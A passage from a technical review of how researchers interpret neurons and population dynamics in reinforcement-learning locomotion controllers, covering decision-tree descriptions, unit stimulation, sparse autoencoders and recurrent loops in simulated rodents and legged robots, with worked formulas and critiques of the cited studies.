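where τ and A are constants of the neuron and f depends on its inputs and on the neurons connected to it. If f stays the same, x settles at f × A / (1/τ + f), and it gets there faster when f is larger. With τ at 1 second and f at 0, the neuron fades to zero with a time constant of 1 second. With f at 3, it moves toward 0.75 × A four times as fast. The input therefore controls both the size and the speed of the response.

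### Turning a neuron into a list of conditions

Wang and colleagues describe each neuron as follows:

1. Run the trained controller 100 times for up to 1,000 steps, and record the observations and the neuron's response at each step.
2. Fit a decision tree that predicts the response from the observations. Each branch compares one observation with a threshold. The tree is at most three branches deep, and each end point must cover at least 10 percent of the recorded steps.
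3. Write down the conditions on the path to each end point.
4. Fit another small tree in the opposite direction, from the neuron's response to the path.

Wang and colleagues call the conditions on a path a logic program. They print this one for a larger HalfCheetah network:

vertical speed ≤ −1.959 and back shin angle ≤ −0.256

In words, the front of the body is dropping fast while the back shin is past a certain angle.

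Step 4 is meant for robots whose true state is hard to measure, such as a car that steers by camera. An observer could infer such a robot's situation from the neuron alone. On HalfCheetah, by the paper's measure, the inferred conditions agreed with the actual state 59 percent of the time for the NCP and 48 to 53 percent for the other designs. These results are weak because a single threshold condition often holds by chance.

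The tree also takes only the current observation as input. If a neuron with memory responds to an event several steps earlier, the tree can capture that response only when the current state still carries a trace of the event. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest trees or logics that can refer to time.

### Measuring disentanglement

A network is easy to read if each neuron follows one thing that no other neuron follows. Researchers call this disentanglement. In image models, they can test it against known factors such as color or shape, but a running body has no agreed list of factors. Wang and colleagues use the paths from all the trees instead and calculate three scores.

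Response variance is how much a neuron's response varies within one path, averaged over paths and neurons. It is low if neurons respond nearly the same way whenever a path's conditions hold.

The mutual information gap compares neurons. Mutual information, I, is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and entropy, H, is the number of bits needed to know whether the path applies. For each path,

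gap = [I(best neuron; path) − corrected I(next neuron; path)] / H(path)

Paths can overlap, as "fast" and "very fast" do, so the correction subtracts the information that the next neuron's own best-matching path shares with this one. Suppose a path applies on half of the steps, so H is 1 bit. The best neuron carries 0.6 bits of information about it and the next neuron carries 0.3, but the next neuron's best-matching path shares 0.2 bits with it. The correction lowers the next neuron's 0.3 bits to 0.1, which makes the gap 0.5 instead of 0.3. The corrected value is only a lower limit on the next neuron's information about the path, so the reported gaps may be too high.

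Modularity looks at one neuron at a time. With K paths in total, it is

1 − [sum of (corrected I with each other path)²] / [(K − 1) × (I with best path)²]

and equals 1 if the neuron carries information about a single path.

The table gives the HalfCheetah averages. GRU and LSTM are standard networks with memory, and ODE-RNN and CfC are networks whose state changes continuously, as in the NCP.

| Network | Variance | Gap | Modularity | Paths per neuron | Conditions per path | Return |
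|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0.0187 | 0.182 | 0.962 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 5,187 |
| GRU | 0.0259 | 0.183 | 0.971 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 3,857 |
| LSTM | 0.0108 | 0.145 | 0.960 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 4,123 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.0210 | 0.188 | 0.970 | 6.0 | 2.6 | 3,473 |
| CfC | 0.0234 | 0.160 | 0.963 | 5.9 | 2.6 | 5,195 |
| NCP | 0.0107 | 0.216 | 0.979 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 5,823 |

The NCP has the best value in every column, and its returns varied least between seeds. Its lead in the gap is smaller than its own spread of 0.042, so that ranking could change with more seeds. The difference in tree size is much clearer. Across the trained networks, those with larger gaps tended to have smaller trees, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.50.

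A small tree isn't always a good sign, though, because a neuron that hardly responds to the body also gets one. In a driving task, one of the NCP's eight command neurons produced no branches, and deleting it changed nothing.

The scores are also partly circular, because the paths come from trees fitted to the same neurons. A network scores well if its neurons differ from each other, even if the differences don't match anything a person would call a skill. Wang and colleagues also asked people to work with the extracted descriptions. Accuracy was 65 percent for the NCP and 60 percent for other networks, with a spread of 5 to 7 points, although people found the NCP's descriptions more satisfying.

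### The stance neuron and the stumble neuron

Wang and colleagues examine two command neurons of a HalfCheetah NCP. Neuron 7's activity rises and falls with the stride. Its tree separates stance from flight using the position of the back thigh and the speed of the front shin, and further branches identify lift-off and touchdown.

They interpret neuron 3 as a response to trouble. One of its branches supposedly marks a foot landing too early, and another marks a body about to flip forward. To support this, they used the neuron's response to find the steps in each branch and averaged the forward reward over the next four steps.

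| Steps later | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Early touchdown" branch | 5.405 | 5.414 | 6.048 | 6.730 |
| All other steps | 6.235 | 6.233 | 6.031 | 5.813 |
| "Forward flip" branch | 7.145 | 6.431 | 5.392 | 4.998 |
| All other steps | 5.360 | 5.794 | 6.425 | 6.664 |

The reward drops right after an "early touchdown", which is consistent with the foot braking the body. After a "forward flip", the reward is high at first and then falls, which is consistent with the body tumbling forward and landing badly.

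The same numbers also reveal how common the branches are. If a branch covers a share p of all steps, then

p × (average in the branch) + (1 − p) × (average elsewhere) = average over all steps

The right-hand side must be nearly the same in all four columns, since each column averages over nearly the same steps. That happens only if p is about 0.24 for the early touchdown and 0.38 for the forward flip. Both values then give an overall average of 6.03 per step.

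So the two "failure" branches together cover about 62 percent of the run. A HalfCheetah that stumbled or flipped for most of its run would hardly average 6 meters per second. Both branches are much more likely to be mainly ordinary parts of the stride, during which forward speed naturally rises and falls. They may include some real stumbles, but a monitor based on them would sound the alarm most of the time. The 10 percent minimum in step 2 also supports this reading, because a tree under that rule can't give a rare event its own end point.

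### A readable neuron may do nothing

The trees describe correlations. Since observations rise and fall together in a steady gait, a tree may pick one observation when the neuron follows another. Like a probe, a tree also doesn't show whether the torques depend on the neuron.

In the driving task, Wang and colleagues removed the NCP's command neurons one at a time and measured what share of the route the car completed before crashing.

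| Neuron removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of route | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

Neurons 3 and 4 have clear trees that depend mostly on the car's speed, but the car drives almost perfectly when either one is removed. Each neuron could compensate for the loss of the other, but nobody tested this by removing both at once.

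Wang and colleagues did not repeat the removal on HalfCheetah, so it is unknown whether the stance neuron matters for running. A quick first check would be to trace the wiring to see which joints neuron 7 could influence directly. Each of the six motor neurons takes input from four command neurons, so a command neuron feeds 2.4 joints on average. Holding neuron 7 at its average value and watching which part of the stride changes would then test the interpretation.

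### Policy Dissection: finding a unit to stimulate

Neuroscientists have stimulated points in the motor cortex of monkeys and mapped the movements that follow. Li and colleagues wanted the same kind of map for a trained controller, without retraining it. Their method, Policy Dissection, has five steps:

1. Run the controller for five episodes. Record every hidden unit and a set of movement variables, such as forward speed, height, turning speed and joint torque.
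2. Cut each recording into overlapping windows of 64 steps and calculate how strongly each frequency is present in each window.
3. For each movement variable, choose the unit whose frequencies match best.
4. Compare the timing of the two signals to decide whether to raise or lower the unit's output.
5. While the robot runs, replace the unit's output with a constant.

For a recorded signal x, step 2 calculates

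F(d, ω) = sum over t of x(t) × W(t − d) × e^(−iωt)

S(d, ω) = |F(d, ω)|²

Here d is the center of the window, ω is the frequency, and W is a weighting that decreases toward the window's edges. Each window starts 16 steps after the previous one starts. For Ant, which acts every 0.05 seconds, a window lasts 3.2 seconds. F contains the strength and timing of each frequency, while S contains only the strength.

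Step 3 picks the unit with the smallest average value of

D = square root of the sum over d and ω of (S of unit − S of variable)²

Step 4 takes the frequency at which the movement variable is strongest and measures the average phase difference p between unit and variable. The constant in step 5 is then

v = c × ρ, with ρ = 1 − 2|p| / π

If the two signals rise and fall together, p is 0 and ρ is 1. If they are half a cycle apart, p is π and ρ is −1, so the method pushes the unit in the opposite direction.

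The strength c is usually chosen by trial and error, but it can also be set by a PID controller, which is a PD controller with an extra term for accumulated error. For example, the controller can compare the desired heading with the actual one and adjust c until they match.

The conference version by Li and colleagues differs in two formulas. It sums absolute differences in D, which could select a different unit. In step 4, it uses the frequency at which the two spectra differ most. One of the signals may barely vary at that frequency, which makes it an odd choice for comparing timing, so they probably meant the other version's formula.

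### What stimulation did

| Robot | Variables whose units they stimulated | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | forward speed | stops |
| Ant | sideways speed and heading | moves to one side, or to the other if the sign changes |
| Ant | turning speed | spins |
| Walker2D | forward speed | slows down |
| Walker2D | joint torque | one knee stops moving, and the body hops on the other leg |
| Cassie | height | crouches or stands on tiptoe |
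| Cassie | knee torque and forward speed | jumps |
| Cassie | height, pitch and knee force | does a backflip |
| A1 | heading or turning speed | turns |
| A1 | forward speed and pitch | stops without rolling forward |

Li and colleagues trained these robots only to move forward. For the backflip, they had to set how long the stimulation lasted, because Cassie would otherwise keep flipping. They may also need another unit to cancel sideways roll if the knees push unevenly. A person using a keyboard could combine Cassie's movements to get through an obstacle course, but this was a demonstration without a measured success rate.

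Li and colleagues did report numbers for their test on the A1, a four-legged robot. They trained it to cross bumpy ground without a camera and then put it among trees, where five people steered it by stimulating units for turning and speed. They compared this with a controller that had a camera and was trained among the obstacles.

| Controller | Reward | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| No camera, no person | 18 ± 11 | 6.6 ± 0.0 |
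| No camera, person stimulates units | 414 ± 93 | 16.9 ± 3.1 |
| Camera, trained among obstacles | 445 ± 191 | 18.6 ± 6.5 |

Stimulation let a person steer the robot, but the person had to do the seeing and planning. Some participants found steering hard because they overlooked the robot's posture. For instance, the robot could roll over if they told it to stop while it was pitching forward on a slope.

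On ANYmal, a PID controller that stimulated a single heading unit tracked a changing heading about as precisely as the robot's normal turning command did, but responded slightly more slowly. This is the best evidence that one unit can control a movement in a graded way. However, Li and colleagues used a controller trained to follow turning commands, with the command set to zero. The network had therefore already learned to turn on command, and the unit may simply be part of the pathway that carries the command to the legs.

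The main gap is that Li and colleagues report no control test that stimulates random units with the same strength. They varied the network's depth and type of unit only in the driving task, where people who stimulated units reached the destination in 88 to 95 percent of runs. For Ant and Walker2D, they analyzed the best of five trained controllers, so it's unclear whether the other four contain similar units.

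A random unit might do quite a lot. If a unit in the last hidden layer normally has the output z, replacing it with v changes each raw torque command by

w × (v − z)

where w is its weight for that joint. Over a stride, z goes up and down while v stays constant, so stimulation mostly adds a constant push to several joints. An unequal push on Ant's legs will often make it turn, and a strong enough push will stop it. Spinning and stopping are therefore weak evidence that the method found the right unit. Steering that reverses with the sign is better evidence, as is control of Cassie's height.

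The missing control takes little compute in a simulator. Raising each of 512 units in one run of 1,000 steps and lowering it in another takes about a million steps, as many as a typical training run. This would show what every unit can cause, without any need to match frequencies.

### Two legs with the same spectrum

Matching by frequency is ambiguous in a steady gait because nearly every signal repeats once per stride. Suppose a two-legged robot swings its hips in opposite directions, with a stride of eight time steps. Suppose also that unit A drives the left hip, unit B drives the right hip, and unit C isn't connected to any joint. Power is the square of the size of the swing.

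| Signal | Step 0 | Step 2 | Step 4 | Step 6 | Power | Difference from left hip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left hip | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | – |
| Unit A | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Unit B | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit C | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only unit A drives the left hip, but it ranks last because its swing is slightly smaller. If the algorithm picks B, which is half a cycle away from the left hip, it reverses the sign. It would then pull the right leg back to move the left leg forward. If it picks C, which is a quarter of a cycle away, ρ is 0 and the algorithm does nothing.

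The published formulas compare raw power, so the choice can depend on the units of measurement. Measuring the hip in degrees instead of radians multiplies its power by about 3,300. Every network unit would then be far too weak to match the hip, and the most active one would be chosen. The code may rescale the signals first, a step missing from the formulas.

Li and colleagues use a series of windows because it preserves some timing. This works for changes slower than a window, such as a gradual turn or a slowdown on rough ground, but in a steady gait all the windows look alike. The method should therefore be more reliable for heading and speed than for the swing of a particular joint. It should also work well for body height, because a body on two evenly alternating legs bounces twice per stride and so has a different main frequency from the hips. Most of the demonstrated movements involve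 variables like these.

The sign rule also has a problem when a force swings a mass back and forth with little friction, because the force runs a quarter of a cycle ahead of the speed. A unit that supplies the force then gets ρ = 0, while a unit that only copies the speed gets ρ = 1. Trial and error can correct a wrong sign or strength, but then the matching contributes less to the success.

Comparing the signals with their timing intact would distinguish A from B. An intervention is needed to tell A from a unit that copies A but drives nothing.

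### Stimulation and normal function

Even a perfectly controlled stimulation experiment does not show what the unit does without stimulation. Suppose two units in the last layer of an Ant network both affect turning, each with a weight of 0.5.

| Unit | Normal range | Largest normal effect | Effect when set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | −0.02 to 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| V | −0.4 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

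In normal running, V can turn the body 20 times as hard as U, but stimulation makes them look equally important. Setting U to 1 also takes it to 50 times its usual maximum, so the body's later behavior may have little to do with what the controller learned. In a network with tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, the imposed value v can even exceed what the unit can produce, since the formula doesn't limit it.

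The opposite experiment is to take away a unit's normal variation. *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots* (2024) does this in a simulated ANYmal by holding a unit at its average over the stride. This is gentler than setting it to zero, which could itself act as a constant push. Together, the two experiments are much more informative than either alone. For a unit that seems to control turning, the possible results are:

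| Stimulating it turns the body | Holding it at its average impairs normal turning | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | helps produce normal turns |
| yes | no | can cause turns, but other units produce or can take over the normal ones |
| no | yes | needed for turning, but not enough by itself |
| no | no | probably only follows the turn |

The robot has to turn during the test, for example to correct its heading after a sideways push, because a unit for turning could look useless on a straight run. Stimulation should also stay within the unit's recorded range, and the researcher should predict the size of the turn from the unit's weights beforehand.

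Li and colleagues report stimulating units in their robots, but not reading them. Their results show that stimulating a few units is enough to steer a trained controller, which is useful in practice, but not that Ant normally uses those units to turn or that Cassie normally uses them to keep its height. The backflip is the clearest example, because a robot trained to move forward doesn't normally do backflips, so producing them can't be the units' normal function.

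### Removing units and sparse autoencoders

Very little work since then has removed or altered single units in ordinary MuJoCo locomotion controllers. Guenter and Sideris removed many units from Hopper networks, but they did so during training, when the remaining units could adapt. In a simulated rat, Bhattasali and colleagues silenced groups of units whose roles were known in advance. Some researchers have disturbed the activity of whole recurrent networks, and *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots* (2023) found that whether the gait shifts depends on the direction of the disturbance. As recently as September 2026, Tommaselli and colleagues wrote that the representations in locomotion networks were poorly understood.

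Few studies examine neurons in other kinds of learned controller either. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) matches neurons to combinations of human-defined concepts, much as Wang and colleagues match them to conditions. It calls this approach underused in reinforcement learning.

Single units may also be the wrong thing to look at, since a network can spread one quantity over many units and mix several quantities in each. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a second network that turns the activity h of a layer into a longer list of numbers, called features, and then rebuilds h from them. In its common form, training minimizes

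(size of the error in rebuilding h)² + λ × (sum of the features' sizes)

A larger λ leaves fewer features active at a time. Ideally, each feature then stands for one quantity, and a researcher can switch it on to test its effect.

Nobody appears to have published a sparse autoencoder for a small MuJoCo locomotion controller such as Hopper's or HalfCheetah's. The closest examples come from much larger robot models, as in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), and from games. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a game-playing agent's features with concepts such as the shape the agent selects.

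In *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, DuPlessie trained autoencoders on 24 networks that play the video game Ms. Pacman. Each autoencoder had 2,048 features for a layer of 512 units and allowed 50 to be active at once. Many features seemed interpretable, but 70 to 85 percent never became active. That left roughly 300 to 600 working features, about as many as the layer's units. The networks that played best had a moderate number of working features, which DuPlessie suggests may be close to the number the game requires.

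Sparse autoencoders may suit locomotion less well than Ms. Pacman. They work best when most quantities are irrelevant most of the time, as a power-up is when no enemy is near, but Hopper's tilt and height matter at almost every step. The activity of a HalfCheetah network also repeats with each stride, and an autoencoder can reconstruct this cycle by assigning one feature to each part of it. The features would then look like gait phases, even if the network computes its actions the same way throughout the stride.

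One could check for this problem by training a second autoencoder directly on the 17 observations. If its features divide the stride in the same way, the division comes from the gait and may not reflect anything the network computes. If the network's features differ, one can then switch one of them on at the wrong moment of the stride and check whether this produces the predicted torques and landing.

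## Recurrent networks in a simulated rodent and a four-legged robot

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate quantities that a network spreads over many units. Most researchers who study controllers with memory look instead at the pattern across a whole layer. A recurrent network passes its own activity on to the next step:

- next h = F(h, observation)
- action = G(next h)

Here h is the list of activities in the recurrent layer. The closed loop now has two changing states, the body's and the network's, and each affects the other.

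Single units are even harder to interpret in a recurrent network. If a researcher changes one unit, the change spreads to the others at the next step, so the result includes their effects too. The layer can also encode a quantity that no single unit tracks. For example, if one unit encodes speed + tilt and another encodes speed − tilt, neither tracks tilt alone, but half their difference equals the tilt.

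### Components, fixed points and similarity

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which activity varies most. If three units vary over a stride as sin t, 2 sin t and cos t, the first two rise and fall together, so one number describes both. A weighted combination of these two is the first principal component and accounts for 83 percent of the total variance. The third unit is the second component and accounts for the other 17 percent. Together, the three activities trace an ellipse in a plane. The largest components aren't always the most important, because the corrections that prevent a fall may account for very little of the variance.

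A fixed point is a pattern of activity that reproduces itself as long as the input stays constant. Consider a network with one unit:

next h = tanh(2h)

The unit has fixed points at 0, 0.96 and −0.96. Near a fixed point, each step multiplies the distance from it by a factor λ. This factor is 2 near 0 and 0.17 near 0.96, so activity that starts at 0.1 moves away from 0 and reaches about 0.96 in about seven steps. The unit can therefore store whether a past input pushed it up or down. In a larger network, each fixed point has one λ for each independent direction. The fixed point is an attractor if every λ is below 1 in size, and a saddle point if activity approaches it in some directions and leaves in others.

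Representational similarity analysis compares layers whose units don't correspond to each other. The researcher measures how similar a layer's activity is across each pair of behaviors, then does the same for another layer or for the movement itself. The following numbers are invented.

| Pair of behaviors | Joint speeds | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| walking and running | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
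| walking and rearing | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| running and rearing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Layer A groups the behaviors much as the joint speeds do, but this match, like a successful probe, doesn't show that the layer uses the joint speeds for anything. Layer B groups walking with rearing, perhaps because the animal does both while searching.

### The virtual rodent

Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019), in *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, applied methods from neuroscience to a simulated rat. They built its body in MuJoCo from measurements of laboratory rats and gave it 38 controllable degrees of freedom, compared with Hopper's three. *A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze*, which uses the same kind of rat, reports 148 inputs from the body, compared with Hopper's eleven. Merel's rat also has a camera on its head.

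A single network learned four tasks:

- run along a corridor and jump over gaps
- collect orbs in a maze
- climb out of a hilly bowl
- touch a ball twice, 800 milliseconds apart, with a tolerance of 100 milliseconds

The network received no input identifying the task, so it had to infer the task from the camera image. The last task also requires some way of measuring the time between the touches, which no standard MuJoCo task does.

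The network has a recurrent core that is trained to predict future reward. The core's output goes to a policy module of one to three more recurrent layers, which produce the actions. The training signal for actions does not flow back into the core.

Activity in the core typically fluctuated over 1 to 10 seconds, and activity in the policy layers over less than a second. Merel and colleagues then separated the rat's movements into fast ones (5 to 25 cycles per second) and slow ones (0.3 to 5 cycles per second). In the similarity analysis, the policy layers matched the fast movements better than the core did, and the core matched slow movements better than fast ones. In networks with three policy layers, the first was more closely related to slow movements and the last to fast ones.

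The network's design favors this result, even though it looks like a hierarchy that emerged during training. The core learned only to predict expected reward, which changes over seconds, while the policy module has to choose new actions at every step. Merel and colleagues acknowledge that the two roles fit the training objectives. Training the core on the actions as well would show how much of the division remains. The gradual change across the three policy layers is more interesting because all three had the same objective.

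The policy layers also reused similar activity when the same behavior, such as running, occurred in different tasks, while activity in the core differed between tasks. Networks with only one policy layer reused more of their activity across tasks. Merel and colleagues suggest this is because a smaller network has to rely on a smaller, shared set of patterns.

Even the last policy layer showed no strong match with the forces at the joints. The layer may still contain the information it needs to move the body. Bhattasali and colleagues note that this simulated rat originally took target positions as commands, not torques, so the forces also depended on where the joints were. The commands could also occupy a small part of the layer's activity, which a comparison of whole layers would barely detect.

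Between the two touches of the ball, different units peaked at different times, with peaks spread across the whole interval. Sorting units by peak time makes almost any collection of smooth signals look like a sequence, so a sorted plot alone is weak evidence of one. The sequence also repeated reliably across trials, which is stronger evidence.

### Silencing and replaying activity

To test the division of roles, Merel and colleagues altered activity in two trained networks during the ball task. They ranked units by how much their activity changed during a chosen movement, then held a group of them at their average values. Holding 64 units of the last policy layer this way disrupted a spinning jump. Holding a group of core units left the jump intact, but the rat sometimes missed the orb.

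A large effect in the last layer is unsurprising, since 64 units are half of that layer and its output directly determines the actions. The result for the core is more informative because the damage affected the aim but left the movement intact. However, Merel and colleagues describe this effect as limited and occasional, so it supports the division of roles but doesn't prove it.

They also tried to produce movements by overwriting a layer's memory with its average activity during a natural spin. This pattern came from the network's own activity, whereas the single-unit stimulation of Ant and Cassie used constant values. Replaying it sometimes made the rat spin, depending on its posture and what it was already doing. Replay worked more reliably in layers near the output. In the core, it rarely caused spins but produced sporadic dashes like those of a rat searching the maze.

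### Comparison with real rats

Because the simulated body resembles a rat's, researchers can also compare the network with a rat's brain. In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) trained a network to make the body imitate movements recorded from real rats in an open arena. They then tested how well the network's activity predicted neural activity in the rats' motor cortex and dorsolateral striatum, a deeper region involved in movement.

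The numbers changed after publication because a bug in the processing code had led the researchers to exclude many usable neurons. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2025), in *Author Correction*, give these totals:

| Region | Neurons recorded, 2024 | Neurons recorded, corrected | Neurons in the prediction test, 2024 | Neurons in the prediction test, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striatum | 1,249 | 2,654 | 732 | 1,788 |
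| Motor cortex | 843 | 1,177 | 769 | 1,095 |

The conclusions did not change and the effects were of similar size, which is reassuring because the corrected test includes more than twice as many striatal neurons.

A network and a rat that make the same movements will have correlated activity even if they produce those movements in different ways. The network therefore has to predict the rat's neural activity better than simpler descriptions do. According to the review *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025), it fit the recordings better than the alternative models did. This result supports the idea that these brain regions help turn a desired movement into the commands that produce it, but it doesn't show that the rat's neurons are connected like the network's units or perform the same steps.

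*The embodied brain* (2026), another review, describes a further test in which the researchers disturbed internal variables of the control network. The results supported the principle of minimal intervention, which holds that a controller corrects only the errors that affect the task. The same distinction applies in Hopper, where an error in tilt can end the run but an error in horizontal position carries no penalty.

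*MIMIC-MJX* (2025) turns the approach into a general tool that fits motion-tracking data to an animal model and trains a controller to imitate it. The spinal-circuit controller of Bhattasali and colleagues learned without imitation, using simple rewards on a revised version of the rat's body. Like real rats, it sped up mainly by keeping its feet on the ground for less time, while swing time stayed about the same. At intermediate speeds, its steps were longer than a real rat's. Bhattasali and colleagues suggest comparing it with an imitation-trained network on the same body, which would show whether the body or the circuit is responsible.

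### Loops in the activity of a walking robot

The population methods are easier to apply to robots that walk at a commanded speed, because the same movement repeats hundreds of times. In *From Data-Fitting to Discovery*, Rush, Jayaram and Humbert (2023) trained a simulated ANYmal with PPO. Its controller has a recurrent layer of 128 cells and sets twelve joint torques every 20 milliseconds. During steady walking, the recurrent activity followed a smooth, nearly elliptical loop in its first few principal components, while the torques traced something closer to a figure eight.

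The researchers measured this difference with a quantity called tangling. With x for the activity and v for its rate of change, tangling at time t is

Q(t) = largest value over t′ of |v(t) − v(t′)|² / (|x(t) − x(t′)|² + ε)

where ε is a tenth of the variance of x. Q is high if two nearly identical states move off in different directions. For the circle (cos t, sin t), Q never exceeds 1. The figure eight (sin t, sin 2t) passes through its center twice with different velocities. The squared difference between these velocities is 4 and ε is 0.1, so Q reaches 40.

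Low tangling is useful in a network that computes its next state from its current one, because where two paths cross, a little noise could send the activity down the wrong one. Studies of monkeys turning a hand pedal suggested this idea, and in *Motor cortex activity across movement speeds is predicted by network-level strategies*, artificial networks trained to reproduce the monkeys' muscle activity also had low tangling. The robot's recurrent layer was also less tangled than its torques. However, the layer's activity looped in opposite directions for forward and backward walking, while the monkeys' motor cortex activity rotated the same way for both directions of pedaling.

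As the commanded speed rose from 0.8 to 2 meters per second, the loops stretched and shifted but did not overlap. When the researchers pushed the robot, its activity returned to the loop within one or two strides. They conclude that the loop is a stable limit cycle. The recording shows only one robot and one push, so it doesn't measure how reliably the activity returns.

### Training windows, fixed points and recovery

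In *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, the same group asked what distinguishes a robust controller from a fragile one. They trained two recurrent networks, tracing the effects of memory back 4 steps (80 milliseconds) in one and 16 steps (320 milliseconds) in the other, and a third network with no memory. They trained each kind with and without random pushes. At each step, a push had a 1 percent chance of starting and a 2 percent chance of ending, so the robot was being pushed for about a third of its training time. Each component of the force was at most 0.23 times body weight.

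The tests used much stronger sideways pushes, and memory helped only with a suitable training method. Without pushes in training, the network with no memory recovered most often. Training with pushes helped the 4-step network modestly and the 16-step network a great deal. The 16-step network then recovered reliably from pushes of up to 3 times body weight in one direction and 3.5 times in the other, compared with 1.5 and 2.5 times for the 4-step network.

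The researchers then looked for fixed points with the sensory input set to zero. They started from many random states, adjusted each one until the network barely changed it, and grouped the results.

| Network | Attractors | Marginally stable points | Saddle points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-step | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4-step | 2 | 1 | 4 |

They associate the extra saddle points with poor balance. When they set the sensory input to zero and commanded the robots to stand, the 16-step robot stood still and the 4-step robot stepped in place. But they appear to have compared only one network of each kind, and networks trained the same way with different seeds might also have different numbers of fixed points. The networks differed in their training windows, so the comparison doesn't show how training with pushes affects fixed points.

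Fixed points, where activity doesn't change, don't easily explain the stepping itself. If the input really was constant, the 4-step network must have been producing its own rhythm, which a search for fixed points can't find. That would conflict with another result in the same paper, that fragile robots kept walking after the researchers reset their recurrent activity to zero. The researchers interpret this as a sign that these robots rely more on their senses and less on memory.

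Small changes to the 16-step network's activity permanently shifted the timing of the gait if they were along the loop, but soon faded if they were across it. Any stable limit cycle behaves like this. Errors across the cycle shrink because λ is below 1 there, but λ is exactly 1 along the cycle because nothing pulls back a body that is slightly ahead in its stride. The result therefore confirms the cycle but doesn't show whether the network or the body maintains it.

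The researchers offer a tentative explanation for why the 16-step robot recovers better. A push accelerates the body, but the robot doesn't measure acceleration directly. They suggest that the recurrent layer may store it, and that the longer training window, unlike the shorter one, covers a whole 100-millisecond push. They based this on single trials and say they would need further decoding analysis to support the claim. They also wanted to test pushes at other points in the stride.

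### Seven memory cells and a hip reflex

In *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots*, the group varied the timing of the pushes. They disabled parts of the network to see which ones recovery depends on, but didn't decode acceleration from the recurrent activity. They trained four controllers, all with the 16-step window, and pushed the robot sideways for 80 milliseconds with a force of 3.5 times its weight. The table shows how often it recovered, averaged over pushes at different points in the stride.

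| Training | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Flat ground | 0% |
| Flat ground with pushes | 0% |
| Rough terrain | 3.6% |
| Rough terrain with pushes | 54.1% |

Training with pushes helped only when combined with rough terrain. The best controller recovered from almost every push that came just as two diagonally opposite feet landed, but from only 5 percent of those that came 200 milliseconds later.

To recover, the best robot swung one hind leg far out to the side. The researchers looked for the sensors this reflex depended on by holding one type of reading at its average during the push. Holding the roll speed reading reduced the recovery rate from 100 to 12 percent, and holding the sideways velocity reading reduced it to zero. Holding the roll speed reading had no visible effect on undisturbed walking, so testing only undisturbed walking would not have revealed this sensor's role in balance.

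The memory cells gave a similar result. When the researchers held all the recurrent units at their averages, the robot still walked, though at 1.6 meters per second instead of 2. But holding just seven of the 128 memory cells cut recovery from 100 to 3 percent. Random groups of cells had a comparable effect only when they included nearly the whole layer. This is much stronger evidence than a fall after arbitrary damage, because the researchers compared the seven cells with random groups and showed that the robot can still walk without its memory.

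The seven cells are necessary for this controller to recover from this push at this point in the stride, but that doesn't mean recovery in general requires memory. In the earlier study, the network with no memory recovered better than the 4-step network.

### A loop may only follow the body

The low-dimensional loops are the best-known result from these controllers, but even a very simple unit that follows its input will produce one. Consider a unit that averages its previous activity with the current input:

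h now = 0.5 × (h before) + 0.5 × input

Suppose the input is a joint angle that follows a cosine of height 1, with eight time steps per stride. The unit's activity is then a cosine of height 0.68 that lags the joint by 29 degrees, and plotting the activity against the joint angle gives an ellipse. After a disturbance, the error halves at every time step and is below 1 percent of its initial size after seven. Changing the stride frequency changes the height and the lag, so each speed has its own loop. The loop, the recovery and the separation by speed all appear even though the unit generates no rhythm itself.

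*Neural dynamics of robust legged robots* itself calls cyclic activity in a walking controller unsurprising. The gait phases of HalfCheetah have the same problem, since one can find them in recorded states no matter what controls the body.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, studied how a repeating input can produce such a loop. Their networks solved mazes and simple video games. After each attempt, the networks restarted from the same place but kept their memory, so they received nearly the same sequence of observations each time, which drove their activity into a loop. To measure stability, the researchers disturbed the activity slightly and averaged the logarithm of the disturbance's growth factor at each step. The average was negative in trained networks, where the disturbance shrank, and positive in untrained ones.

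Li and colleagues also replayed recorded observations to a network from many random starting states and kept only the loops whose actions matched those that had produced the observations. Trained networks had such loops and untrained ones didn't, so not every network forms them under a repeating input. However, the test shows that the network and its surroundings sustain the loop together, and a Hopper controller with no memory would also pass it. Li and colleagues did not study continuous control and say that the dynamics there may be different.

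A control experiment would determine whether a walking robot's network generates the rhythm or only follows the body. The network would run without the body, with the sensory input held at its walking average and the speed command left on. Its activity will keep cycling if it generates the rhythm, but will settle at a fixed point, as the averaging unit does, if it only follows the body. Bhattasali and colleagues' spinal circuit would be a good check on the method, because its units can burst in alternation without rhythmic input.

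The existing evidence weakly suggests that these networks follow rhythms in their sensory input rather than generate their own. With zero sensory input, the 16-step network's activity spiraled into its two attractors, and the best controller of 2024 could walk with its whole memory held constant. However, the zero-input test included a command to stand rather than walk, so a rhythm might still appear with the right constant input.

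### Sudden changes during training

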